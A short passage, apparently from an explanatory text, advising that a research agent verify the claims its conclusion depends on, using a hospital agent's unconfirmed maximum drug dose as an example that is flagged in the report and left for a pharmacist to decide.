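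Checking every sentence this way would be slow and expensive, so an agent should concentrate on the claims its conclusion depends on. If a hospital's research agent found a new maximum dose in its last search, it should confirm the publisher and look for the regulator's own record before writing anything. If it can't find that record, it should state in the report where the figure came from and that it is unconfirmed, and a pharmacist should decide whether to use it.
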